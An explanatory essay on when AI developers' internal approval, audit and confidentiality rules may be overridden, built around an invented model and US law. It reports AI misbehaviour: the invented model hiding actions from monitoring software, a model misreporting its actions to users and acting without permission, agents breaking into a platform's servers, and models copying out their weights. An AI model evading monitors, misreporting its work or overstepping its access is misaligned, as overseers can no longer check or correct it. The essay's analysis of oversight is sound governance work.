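# When the internal approval and audit rules of AI developers may be overridden

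## Approval rules, audit rules and what it means to override them

The companies that train the most capable AI models have internal rules about who must approve a model before it is trained or released to customers, what outside reviewers may examine and publish, and what employees may tell outsiders. Following these rules is usually easy and right. The hard cases arise when an employee, an auditor or a public official believes that following a rule will allow serious harm, and considers acting against the rule.

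Such rules matter most at *frontier developers*, the companies behind the most compute-intensive models. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for training a single model, and places stricter duties on developers whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. A developer usually sets out its main promises in a *safety framework*, a published document stating which risks the developer tests for and what must happen at each level of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Legislators have begun to write these frameworks into law, so some of the promises now have legal force.

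### Three kinds of rule

An *approval rule* specifies who must agree before the company trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "deployment decision protocols" for the approval rules that govern whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available.

In other dangerous industries, the people who approve a system often rely on a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers do not yet have full safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should come before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (in reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and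 receives rewards for success). It treats full safety cases as something to build towards, because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers do not face in the same way. People who approve AI systems today may therefore have less evidence than the term "safety case" suggests.

An *audit rule* is a rule or contract term that sets what a reviewer may see, whom they may question and what they may publish. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, accepted such terms in November 2026 when it agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The blogger thezvi reproduces them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for *redactions*, the removal of confidential information from Apollo's report, even where that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding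 is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It may report what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

A *confidentiality rule* sets who inside the company may access which information and whom they may share it with. It applies to far more people than an approval rule does, because nearly all employees handle confidential information but most never sign off on a model.

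### One model, from training to release

The AI developer Aldgate, its new model Tern, and the people, dates and trouble described are invented. The stages follow OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), in which the company separates research, internal use and external release and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

| Step | The decision | Who signs | Audit and confidentiality rules in play |
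|---|---|---|---|
| Training, March | May the large training run start and continue? | Head of research, head of safety and chief scientist, each with a veto | Only the training and safety teams may open the run's logs |
| Internal use, June | May staff use Tern for real work, and with which tools? | Head of safety, on the advice of a safety group | Staff may not discuss Tern outside Aldgate |
| Outside audit, August | What may the auditor test and publish? | General counsel, who signs the contract | Twenty business days of access; Aldgate may ask for redactions |
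| Release, September | Do customers get Tern? | Chief executive, on the safety group's advice; a board committee oversees | The auditor's report appears; the model's weights stay secret |

The three vetoes in March resemble what OpenAI recommended in September 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers should review the safety case, each with the power to stop the run, and the managers in charge of the run should answer for it in their performance reviews. Aldgate's approval also requires the staff on call to pause the run if monitoring software raises a top-priority alert and they cannot establish within thirty minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the same duty for the company's own teams.

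Internal use is the least clear-cut step. A product for customers has a version number and a launch date, but a model in internal use is continuously fine-tuned and integrated "without natural checkpoints", as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) puts it, often with fewer safeguards than the public version. By August, the version of Tern that Aldgate's engineers use differs somewhat from the one the head of safety approved in June. Outsiders know much less about how real developers approve internal use than about how they approve releases, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and some researchers suspect that developers largely lack internal mechanisms for approving it. That suspicion is too pessimistic for at least one company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that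 Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of its model Claude Mythos Preview (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before opening it to wide internal use.

Aldgate's safety group records why it accepts the remaining risk and states that its approval lapses if Tern proves able to hide its actions from the monitoring software. The idea comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company commits to documenting the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. An employee who shows that such a condition has been met is enforcing the approval's terms.

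The auditor arrives in August on terms like Apollo's. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least twenty business days.

Then the chief executive decides. He may go against the safety group's advice, just as OpenAI's leadership may reject its advisory group's recommendations under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A release that the safety experts opposed can therefore follow the rules, and so can a refusal to release. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to press coverage quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. This decision did not override any rule, because the people who made it had the authority to refuse.

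Late in August, a monitoring engineer at Aldgate finds forty test runs in which Tern hid its actions from the monitoring software. The safety case for release does not mention these runs.

### What the rules are for

Before asking what the engineer may do, consider what Aldgate would lose if everyone in her position simply did what they thought best.

It would lose informed decisions, to begin with. She has seen forty runs, while the people who sign are supposed to see all the evidence, including anything that explains those runs or makes them more worrying. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for setting out that evidence in an explicit argument, because writing it out tests the reasoning and lets others find gaps. The document is supposed to expose gaps like the forty missing runs, provided that someone who knows about them gets to read it.

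Accountability would also weaken. When a named person has signed, the board, and later perhaps a court, knows whom to ask. Published disclosures similarly give outsiders a record against which to check a company's later claims, as Charnock and colleagues argue.

The case for secrecy is stronger than critics of the companies sometimes acknowledge. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model for most purposes. OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, logging and a requirement that several people approve access, and that it watches for unusual behaviour by its own staff. The EU code requires developers to defend against insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out. Descriptions of safeguards are sensitive as well. Charnock and colleagues report that a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates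 dangerous capabilities in AI, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. Publishing the details before anyone had fixed them would have helped attackers. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a promise of confidentiality can make a company less wary of outside reviewers, so that the reviewers learn more.

All of this can equally serve to hide problems. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers may hold back governance information because it reveals inadequate processes, and thezvi reports that three former OpenAI researchers said the November audit terms make it easy for the company to hide things. The criticism has some merit. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affected its conclusions is a real protection, but the embedded assessors have no access to the company's internal chat and may speak only to certain people,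 and they can hardly object to the withholding of a document they don't know exists. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments in that programme checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Finally, requiring several signatures protects against one person's mistake. That person may be the reckless executive people usually have in mind, or an engineer who has misread a log that a colleague could have explained in five minutes. Anyone arguing for an override has to address this risk, because the person overriding the rule will nearly always feel sure of being right.

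### Six acts, and which of them override a rule

To *override* a rule is to act against its result, or to stop that result from taking effect, without the consent the rule requires. Five options are open to Aldgate's engineer and one more to a regulator. They are ordered here by how far the actor's own judgement replaces the authorised one, from least to most.

1. She uses a *built-in exception*, a departure that the rule itself allows. If one of the forty runs is still live and nobody can clear the alert in thirty minutes, she pauses it. This is not an override, because Aldgate handed her that judgement in advance.
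2. She *escalates*, taking the dispute to a higher body inside the company, in this case the board's safety committee. This is no override either. The authorised people still decide, and they know more than before.
3. She refuses to take part, and will not run the last checks before release. A colleague can run them, so Tern still ships and the approval stands, whatever her employment contract may have to say about it. The picture changes if nobody else can do the job: then her refusal stops the release, and it is an override in all but name.
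4. She discloses the forty runs to someone outside. Unless the company or the law permits this, she overrides the confidentiality rule. She has replaced Aldgate's judgement about who should know, and left its judgement about the release alone. An auditor who prints a passage that Aldgate had validly redacted does the same to an audit rule. Some reports are *protected disclosures*, for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made them.
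5. A regulator issues a *stop order*, a binding official order to halt the training, use or release of a model. This overrides the approval outright. The official's judgement displaces the company's completely, though it is a judgement that the law has asked the official to make.
6. She blocks the release herself, say by revoking the credentials that the launch team needs. Her judgement displaces everyone else's on the very question that Aldgate reserved for them, and nobody asked her for it.

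The ranking measures how far a person decides a matter that somebody else had the authority to decide, not the impact of the act or how wrong it is. If it measured impact, one could argue for swapping the last two, since Aldgate can restore a password in an afternoon but cannot lift a stop order at all. Leaking Tern's weights is an act of the fourth kind and could do far more damage than an afternoon's delay.

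Public authorities can also act without issuing an order. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. A lawsuit does not by itself override a developer's approval, but a court order could.

Real cases are harder to classify than Aldgate's, mostly because the two sides disagree about what happened. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said publicly that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak replied that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and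 that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, in July. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI maintained that the information had moved "outside established company procedures" and that the misconduct went beyond sharing it with an outside organisation, according to statements collected in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

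If Korbak is right about his own case, he used a permission that came with the assignment and did not override any rule. If OpenAI is right, the three overrode a confidentiality rule, which raises the question of whether they had good reason to. The October statements contain too little detail for an outsider to tell which account is right.

### The executive in a hurry

Suppose instead that Aldgate's chief executive, impatient because a rival has just launched, orders Tern's release on the eighth of the auditor's twenty days. If the rules don't give him that power, this is also an override as defined above. But it would be a mistake to hold him to the same standard as the engineer.

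She adds a check, while he removes one. If she is wrong, Aldgate ships a sound model a few weeks late, but if he is wrong, customers already have a model that hides what it does. He can also change the rule openly, which she can't. OpenAI, for example, says its executives may propose changes to its governance framework, but material changes go before a board committee and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days. He also stands to gain from speed, while she probably stands to lose her job.

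OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research from the security standards it adopted after the Hugging Face break-in, and estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. An executive might add that every month of waiting gives the market to someone less careful. These are decent arguments for changing the rule, but they do little to justify quietly skipping it. The same judgment applies regardless of job title, so it covers an employee who posts Tern's weights online because he believes in open models, since he has also removed a safeguard.

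The engineer still has to decide what to do about the forty omitted runs, and she should start with the questions that are easiest to answer. She should first find out what force the rule has, since the law may already have taken the decision away from Aldgate. If the rule does bind her, she should look for an unused exception or appeal inside the company. She should test the rule itself only if those have failed or would come too late. Under the *gross injustice test*, a rule loses its claim to be followed when its result is intolerably unjust. Under the *systematic deception test*, an approval or audit loses its authority when someone repeatedly and deliberately misled the people who gave it about what mattered. She does not yet know whether anyone left the forty runs out on purpose. Even if a rule fails one of these tests, not every response is allowed, because an employee, an auditor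 and a regulator hold different powers and each has to stay within their own. Others can then judge whether she chose rightly, based on what she could have known in August.

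## How a company's rules differ from state law, and when the law sets them aside

Whether Aldgate's engineer may show the forty runs to an outsider depends first on the legal force of the confidentiality rule. A company's rules rest on authority the board delegates and on promises that employees and contractors make, and courts enforce only some of those promises. A company has no power to legislate, although this rule resembles a statute to the people who work under it, because lawyers wrote it in numbered paragraphs and breaking it can end a career.

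### Where a company rule gets its force

An approval rule gets its authority from the board of directors. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, gives the job of managing a company to its board or to people the board directs. A board can't make every decision itself, so it delegates most of them to the chief executive and reserves some for other people. The head of safety's signature on Tern counts because the board, or someone acting for it, decided that it should. The board can therefore waive the rule, but a chief executive can do so only if given that power. If Aldgate's board votes beforehand to cut the audit short, its chief executive may not have broken any rule.

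The engineer's employment contract binds her. Section 2856 of California's Labor Code requires employees to comply substantially with their employer's directions unless obedience is impossible or unlawful, or would impose new and unreasonable burdens. The duty to obey therefore excludes unlawful orders. Aldgate usually punishes a breach by dismissal, and it seldom has to prove the breach, because section 2922 lets either side end a job of indefinite length at will. Her duty of confidentiality outlasts the job, and Aldgate can sue her years later for breaching it.

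An outside auditor reports to no one at Aldgate and owes the company what the audit contract requires, plus what trade-secret law requires of everyone. Researchers who never negotiated a contract may still be restricted by terms of service. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that these terms often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such research.

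These origins also determine who can enforce a rule. Aldgate can enforce its approval rule against its chief executive. The engineer and the people a bad release would harm generally cannot, because Aldgate made them no promise that a court would recognise as a contract.

### A company rule beside a statute

| | Company rule | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | The board, or managers acting for it | An elected legislature |
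| Consent | Employees and auditors sign; the public does not | Citizens vote for legislators, but few ever agree to a particular law |
| Freedom to leave | Resign or decline the contract, sometimes at a high price | Move away, which is harder |
| Publicity | Often confidential, apart from published safety frameworks | Public |
| Independent review | Only what the company sets up, unless a dispute reaches court | Courts interpret it and can strike it down |
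| Sanctions | Dismissal, loss of access, a claim for damages | Fines, court orders and, for crimes, prison |

A company can make a stronger case than the state that people have consented to its rules. Aldgate can fairly hold the engineer to its confidentiality agreement because she read it and signed it in return for a salary. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether ordinary citizens have promised to obey the law at all.

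But she could sign only for herself. If Tern helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, it endangers patients who never agreed to the rule that kept her quiet. Her promise is a strong reason to protect Aldgate's training methods from a competitor, but a much weaker reason to keep silent about a danger to strangers.

Expertise also counts in the company's favour. Aldgate's safety staff have seen test results that no legislator has, and California's legislators acknowledged this kind of expertise when they left each developer to write its own safety framework. But a company has to earn this deference with an approval rule that puts the relevant evidence before competent people who can refuse. Aldgate earns more by publishing the rule and letting outsiders check how it is applied. People have little moral reason to follow an unpublished rule that mainly spares the company embarrassment,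 even if it is valid as a contract.

The conclusion about deference is roughly right, but it holds better for some rules than for others. The main weakness of company rules is that the company is usually the judge in its own case, which matters far more for a rule about concealing test failures than for one about passwords.

People also infer from the comparison that employees rarely need to override company rules, since courts and regulators have authority over the company. The German jurist Gustav Radbruch discussed statutes so unjust that judges should refuse to apply them. A judge facing such a statute may have no higher authority to turn to, whereas Aldgate's engineer can turn to the legal system above her employer.

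But those authorities can only help if they have the relevant power, learn the facts and act in time. California's dealings with OpenAI after the July attack on Hugging Face suggest how difficult this can be. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena in September, two months before he sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. But OpenAI's spokesperson said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to share information.

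If the state's account is accurate, an office with subpoena power still lacked a full list of incidents four months after the attack. Aldgate plans to release Tern within weeks.

Higher authorities therefore weaken the case for blocking a release oneself much more than the case for telling someone. A regulator can stop or punish a company only if it learns the facts, which employees often have. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office has publicly encouraged anyone with relevant information to come forward. The main legal limits on company rules protect people who refuse to break the law or who report a violation, and they restrain directors, but none gives an engineer a general power to cancel a release.

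### Contract terms that courts refuse to enforce

A contract term is void as against public policy when enforcing it would defeat an interest that private parties may not bargain away. The Supreme Court of California applied a useful test for such terms in *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), in which an employee lost his job after telling management of his supervisor's history of embezzlement. The court asked whether employer and employee could validly have agreed in advance that he would keep such information to himself. They could have, because only the employer's interests were at stake, so the dismissal did not violate public policy. The court contrasted this with a term requiring an employee to obey an order to break antitrust law, which would clearly be void, as it later recounted in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998).

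The same question works fairly well for sorting Aldgate's rules. Aldgate and its engineer can agree that she will not tell a rival how it trained Tern, but not that she will falsify test results for a government report. A promise not to mention the forty runs to anybody falls in between, because it protects a legitimate secret in some conversations and may conceal a violation in others.

For such mixed cases, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, recommends that a court refuse to enforce a term only if the public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Aldgate would argue that routine leaks would expose its monitoring to attackers, and a judge would take that seriously. The argument is much weaker against a confidential report to an official responsible for dealing with the danger. Judges can often disregard the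 offending term and keep the rest of the contract, so one void clause rarely frees an employee or an auditor from the others.

### Dismissal for refusing an illegal order

Aldgate can hurt an employee by firing her, without enforcing any contract. California's main limit on that power comes from a dispute over petrol prices.

Gordon Tameny joined Atlantic Richfield, an oil company, in 1960 and later managed its relations with independent service stations around Bakersfield. According to his complaint, the company pressed him to threaten and cajole the station owners into cutting their prices to a level it chose, which violated antitrust law and a court decree against the company. He refused, and Atlantic Richfield fired him in 1975, citing incompetence and unsatisfactory performance in its personnel records.

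In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980), an employee claimed that he was fired for refusing to help fix prices. Before the Supreme Court of California, the company conceded that firing someone for refusing to commit a crime was unlawful, but argued that he could sue only for breach of contract. The majority held that he could also sue in *tort*, the branch of law that deals with wrongs against a person regardless of any promise. This allowed him to seek damages beyond lost pay, including punitive damages. The court reasoned that the law imposes this duty on every employer, so a company cannot remove it by changing the terms of employment. The court was deciding only whether his claim could go forward, so it assumed that his allegations were true and did not find that the company had fixed prices.

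Justice Clark dissented. He wrote that the legislature had made employment terminable at will, with limited exceptions, and that judges should not add another just because they thought they understood society's needs better. His objection has some force for AI, where people disagree deeply about what is dangerous. A court that protected employees from dismissal over any sincere fear about a model would be setting safety policy case by case.

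Later California judges partly addressed this worry by requiring employees to tie their claims to an existing law. *Green* shows how much depends on this requirement. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts for Ralee Engineering. He said that from 1990 he noticed the company was shipping parts that had failed his team's inspections. He objected to supervisors and the company's president, and photocopied inspection reports as proof. In 1991 Ralee closed the night shift and dismissed him and others, while keeping some less experienced inspectors.

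Ralee argued that even if Green's allegations were true, no statute specifically forbade its inspection practices. The majority let Green's claim proceed because federal aviation safety regulations, issued under a safety statute, were a sufficient source of public policy. The claim did not require him to have complained outside the company.

His position was similar to that of Aldgate's engineer, who has also found failures that her employer may be about to ship, but he could cite aviation regulations. In the same opinion, the court repeated its 1994 holding that wrongful discharge is "not a vehicle for enforcement of an employer's internal policies". If Aldgate has broken only its own approval rule, the engineer may have no claim under *Tameny* even if she is right about the danger.

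### Federal limits on secrecy

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates U.S. financial markets, adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, and it expressly bars enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to do so.

The SEC can penalise a company without finding an employee it silenced. In 2015 it fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 over a confidentiality statement used in internal investigations. The statement warned witnesses that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had used the statement to stop someone from contacting the agency. Private companies must comply too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy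 company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards.

The difficulty for an AI employee is that a dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation. The rule becomes relevant if, for example, Aldgate raised money by telling investors that it never releases a model with unresolved monitoring failures, and then released one.

Congress added an exception to trade-secret law in 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). It protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or when they include it in a court filing made under seal. Because the immunity covers any individual, a contractor at an audit firm can rely on it too. Employers must mention it in contracts with employees that govern confidential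 information. An employer that doesn't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that employee under the federal trade-secrets statute.

The immunity is deliberately narrow. It does not cover a post on social media or a call to a journalist, and it does not excuse someone who broke into a system to get the documents. It applies only to trade-secret claims, so an employer might still sue for breach of contract, and the employee would have to answer with the public policy argument.

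### Directors who know that a decision is illegal

The laws discussed so far protect people lower in the company from its rules. Directors' duties apply to those at the top, who can waive an approval rule or authorise a release despite it.

Delaware's judges give directors wide freedom to make business decisions in good faith, even bad ones, but do not let them choose to break the law. In a 2011 ruling about Massey Energy, a coal company where an explosion had killed 29 miners the year before, the state's Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for knowing violations of the law.

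Delaware's courts do not let directors defend a deliberate violation of the law by showing that it was profitable. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two scholars of corporate law, argued in 1982 that managers may, and should, break some economic regulations when doing so is profitable, because the penalty reflects how much society cares about compliance. On this view, which the courts have rejected for directors, a $1 million fine is the price of breaking the rule.

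Directors must also make an honest effort to learn about the dangers central to their business. After a listeria outbreak linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three people in 2015, a shareholder sued its directors, alleging that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019. A frontier developer's board that never asked whether its models evade monitoring might face a similar claim, though such claims are hard to win. Shareholders bring these claims, so an engineer's main influence is over what the directors know. Directors who have read a memo explaining why a release would be illegal would struggle to claim they didn't know.

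### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign.

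OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

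The episode weakens one of the better arguments for deferring to company rules, which is that employees who dislike the rules are free to leave. Employees leaving OpenAI had to accept its harshest rule or put years of earnings at risk, so they were free to leave only in a limited sense.

Publicity, not a court ruling, led OpenAI to change its terms. In July 2024, after that change, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Such terms would violate Rule 21F-17 even if OpenAI never enforced them. California's SB 53 has since gone further for some safety staff, protecting them when they report certain dangers or violations to the authorities.

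Ordinary confidentiality duties survived all of this, and OpenAI needed no clause against criticism to dismiss the three safety researchers in 2026.

### Breaking one's own safety policy

Nearly all of these protections depend on someone breaking the law, or seeming to. What if a developer breaks only its own safety policy?

Bommasani and colleagues described this problem in a June 2025 report that California's governor had requested. Whistleblower protections often cover reports of lawbreaking, they wrote, but a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol "may not violate any existing laws". They suggested that policymakers consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports. They deliberately left out non-disclosure agreements, which makes the gap in protection look smaller than it was. An employee who reported such a release in 2025 could have no whistleblower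 protection and, under *Green*, no claim for wrongful dismissal, and still be bound by her confidentiality agreement.

A company that breaks its own policy could also be breaking a more general law. For example, if it had told customers that it always followed the policy, the breach might make that statement deceptive.

Companies had a reasonable argument against making every departure from their own safety policies an offence. A developer that writes its policy voluntarily can make it ambitious, and experienced staff can adapt it when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. If every departure were an offence, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise as little as possible, or to publish nothing.

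### How SB 53 narrows the gap

California's legislators addressed half of that argument by making publication compulsory. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Because the developer must comply with its framework, its own promises become legal duties. Breaking them can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law firm Mayer Brown reads the provision the same way in *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025).

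A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue at which a developer begins to count as large. The indirect effects probably matter more. A breach of the framework is now a breach of a statute, so the directors can no longer treat it as a matter of business judgement. An employee who refuses to take part can cite a law, as Green did, although a court would still have to decide whether the provision expresses a fundamental public policy. Someone who reports the breach in confidence to an official can now also claim the trade-secret immunity.

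The gap is narrower, but four features of the law keep it open.

- The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons assistance, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An approval rule about privacy or honesty towards users can fall wholly outside it.
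- The law lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including how the developer reviews its safety measures before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It sets no minimum standard for most of the answers, so a vague framework is hard to violate.
- Developers below the revenue threshold have no duty to write a framework, although they must publish some information about each new model and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.
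- A developer can change its framework. It must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, which on a plain reading lets it change the rule first and explain afterwards.

A sceptic would reasonably worry most about the last of these. The law offers some protection, since a large developer must publish a report before or at the time of release that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A chief executive who quietly rewrote the framework the day before a release to permit it would therefore have to describe compliance carefully, but might be able to do so without lying.

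SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the Hugging Face attack, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by August it was asking California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

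One reason for the gap may be the definitions of a reportable incident, most of which require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The duty to comply with a framework has no such requirement, so a developer could in principle owe a penalty for breaking a published promise before anyone is harmed.

California based its lawsuit instead on its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models securely and monitored them. That alleged gap between assurance and practice makes the internal policies relevant to the claim that OpenAI misled people. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, court orders, and the surrender of any wrongful profits, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over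 Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

A company may also have a binding agreement with the state. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by POLITICO, describes one that Bonta signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The agreement required, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If that account is right, OpenAI's managers cannot abolish the committee's review as freely as they could an ordinary internal procedure.

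Aldgate's engineer should therefore read the published framework before she argues about ethics. Suppose Aldgate is a large frontier developer and promises in its framework not to release a model until staff have investigated every test in which the model evaded monitoring. Releasing Tern before staff have investigated the forty runs would then violate SB 53, and neither the chief executive nor the board could authorise it. If Aldgate promises only to "consider" such evidence, it could probably release Tern without breaching the framework, provided someone had considered the runs.

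She should also find out what kind of tests they were. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer is a critical safety incident if the model subverts monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. If Tern hid its actions during ordinary work and demonstrated that level of risk, Aldgate would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, regardless of its confidentiality rule. If the runs came from a test designed to provoke deception, that reporting duty would not apply, and the people at Aldgate with the power to approve the release would still make the decision.

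## Using the exceptions and appeals inside the company

If the law leaves the decision on Tern with Aldgate, the engineer has to persuade someone who can still change it. Aldgate has given her grounds to object, because the safety group's approval lapses if Tern proves able to hide its actions from the monitoring software, and her forty runs suggest that it can.

Real developers' rules contain openings like this one, but they also contain exceptions that let executives proceed with weaker safeguards.

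### Who recommends, who decides and who can reverse the decision

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| Anthropic | In-house experts, who draft a risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust must also approve | No one named, though the board keeps its general authority over managers |
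| Google DeepMind | Teams that prepare the model's safety case | A corporate governance body | No one named |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | No one named |

The Google DeepMind and Meta rows describe frameworks from 2025. xAI's framework from the same year mentioned assigning an owner to each risk but did not include a comparable chain of approval.

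OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the company's advisory group for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The group can decide whether the framework covers a model, ask for more tests and recommend different release conditions. Only the board can reverse the chief executive's decision and impose a different one.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report every three to six months. The officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, also approves relevant training and release decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing directors, normally see the report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. But both bodies must approve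 the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how dangerous other companies' models already are.

Most developers have written down less than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score across twelve companies for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 per cent, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies have published, so a company may do better in practice, but employees will struggle to use an appeal procedure they can't find.

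### Emergency steps and temporary departures

OpenAI's framework has a fast track for when the understanding of a model's safety suddenly changes. The advisory group handles the report urgently, and its chair works with the leadership on an immediate response. This speeds up the decision without changing who makes it. Discovering forty concealed actions weeks before a release would seem to qualify for the fast track.

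An employee at OpenAI could also report an incident. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and lists escalation by employees among the ways it detects incidents. Staff then assess how severe the incident is, look for its cause and check whether the law requires a report to the authorities. Reporting an incident could well be more effective than objecting to the launch, because it starts an investigation rather than a debate about the schedule.

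The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company carry on with a model that needed stronger safeguards than it could put in place immediately. Anthropic would promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The current policy has a broader exception. Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards described in its risk report or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. It should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. The policy sets no such test for temporary changes, so on a plain reading, managers could weaken a safeguard for a week and explain it months later.

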